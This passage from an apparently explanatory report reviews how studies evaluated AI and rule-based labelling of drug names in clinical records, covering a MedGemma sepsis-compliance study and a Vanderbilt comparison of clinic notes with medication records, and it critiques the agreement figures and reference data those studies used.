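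ALIGN could also refer its least certain cases to a person. In a simulation, referring about 30% of cases raised accuracy from 72% to close to 90%, while referring a random 30% would have raised it only to about 80%. The simulation assumes that the person is always right, but human coders in the team's own data gave the contraceptive Anovlar three different ATC groups in the same trial, for the same route. The answer key used whichever code the coders had chosen most often, so some of ALIGN's apparent errors may be cases where the coders themselves disagreed.

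### Fixed rules beside a model's labels

In *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?*, Tripathi, Roy and colleagues (2026) used drug names to check whether hospitals had followed sepsis guidelines. They drew 2,438 episodes from MIMIC-IV, a public set of records from a Boston hospital. To find when a patient received an antibiotic, the program first has to identify which of 1,691 distinct drug strings are antibiotics. Fixed text-matching rules and MedGemma, a small medical model run locally, each labelled every string.

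| Label | Rules | MedGemma | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 141 | 158 | 126 |
| Vasopressor (raises blood pressure) | 29 | 11 | 7 |
| Intravenous fluid | 50 | 44 | 35 |

The paper reports 94.3% agreement between the rules and MedGemma, but 1,426 of the 1,594 strings they agreed on were drugs that both had set aside as irrelevant. Of the 265 strings that at least one method considered relevant, they agreed on 168, or 63%. For vasopressors they agreed on 7 of 33. The errors look complementary, since the rules missed 32 strings that MedGemma called antibiotics and MedGemma missed 22 that the rules called vasopressors.

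When the rules and the model disagreed on a drug's label, Tripathi and colleagues mostly settled it with MedGemma's embeddings, comparing the drug name with each proposed label. This favored the rules in 49 disputes and the model in 48. They call the embeddings an independent reference, but the embeddings come from the same model that produced half the labels. Clinicians reviewed only the disputes that this left unresolved. The study therefore has no human answer key for the drug labels, so its agreement figures don't measure accuracy.

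The disputes rarely affected the results. Only 80 episodes (3.3%) came out differently when the team scored every episode once with the rules' labels and once with MedGemma's. Timing was a larger problem. Only 13% of episodes met the one-hour target for antibiotics, but the clinicians on the project pointed out that many patients receive them before they reach intensive care, and the way the program measures time penalises this. A system can therefore identify the right drug and still support a wrong conclusion about the care.

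### Notes that seem to contradict the medication list

Normalization can also produce disagreements that aren't there. Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History*, compared 27,552 drug mentions in clinic notes at Vanderbilt with the same patients' structured medication records. How often the two sources matched depended almost entirely on the definition of a match:

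| What counts as a match | Mentions matched |
|---|---|
| The same drug label at the same visit | 16.7% |
| The same label, ingredient or broad class at the same visit | 54.9% |
| Any of these within 30 days | 90.2% |
| Any of these at any time | 95.9% |

Neither the strictest nor the loosest matching rule in the table gives the true rate. The strict rule counts a brand name and its generic as different drugs unless the program has linked them. The loose rules count two different drugs in the same class as a match, and these class-only matches make up 38.1% of all mentions at the same visit.

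The team then repeated the comparison with public RxNorm-based mappings, and 41.1% of the mentions (11,310) had no match in the records. The program could not have matched 9,141 of these because it had found no standard entry for the name in the note. About four fifths of the apparent contradictions were therefore gaps in the mapping. Among mentions that did map, 11.8% had no match. The names that the team's own cleaning rules most often failed on included Temodar and Avastin, both familiar cancer brands.

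The team collected names that had failed to match for one group of patients and added them to the mapping as synonyms. When they tested the new mapping on other patients, the unmatched share fell from 39.1% to 32.7%. A hospital using such a comparison to find medication errors would need to do this work first, or staff would spend most of their time on false alarms.

The reference data behind these numbers are also partly machine-made. Qwen2.5-32B proposed the drug mentions, and rules assigned their labels, with recorded corrections to about a tenth of them. In a random check of 1,000 mentions, the reviewers could evaluate only 582, and the labels were right for 92.1% of those. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their records don't establish whether independent people made these judgements. The rules under test also share vocabulary lists with the reference data, which probably inflates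 the rules' scores.

### How much anyone has measured in use

All the evaluations above used stored data. The closest thing to a result from routine work comes from the AI-assisted engine that codes drug names in VigiBase, WHO's database of suspected side effects. It codes about 89% of entries automatically, at about 97% accuracy, according to figures quoted by Chalabianloo and colleagues. These figures cover only name matching.

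Research on language models in drug safety includes few studies of this kind. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 systematic review, puts five studies under medication-safety operations, such as catching dispensing errors, and six under supporting infrastructure. It argues that narrow tasks with a structured reference to check against are closer to practical use than open-ended reasoning about drug safety. Prescription checking is harder because it needs dosing and interaction rules as well as names. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a design in which a model splits each check into smaller queries to a drug knowledge base and uses the patient's profile to discard rules that don't apply.

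None of the studies in this section randomly assigned clinicians or patients to groups with and without a tool, so none can show that lookup prevented a medication error. Only the sepsis study measured patient outcomes, and it evaluated the hospital's care rather than the software. Episodes with high compliance had shorter intensive care stays than those with low compliance (3.8 days against 5.1), but compliance and length of stay were almost uncorrelated across all episodes (−0.026).

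<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the report: Hakim et al. is left out. The researcher's note says the journal version was refused as "not to be used" and leaves open whether that also covers the preprint. If the preprint is cleared, it belongs under the last sub-heading. -->
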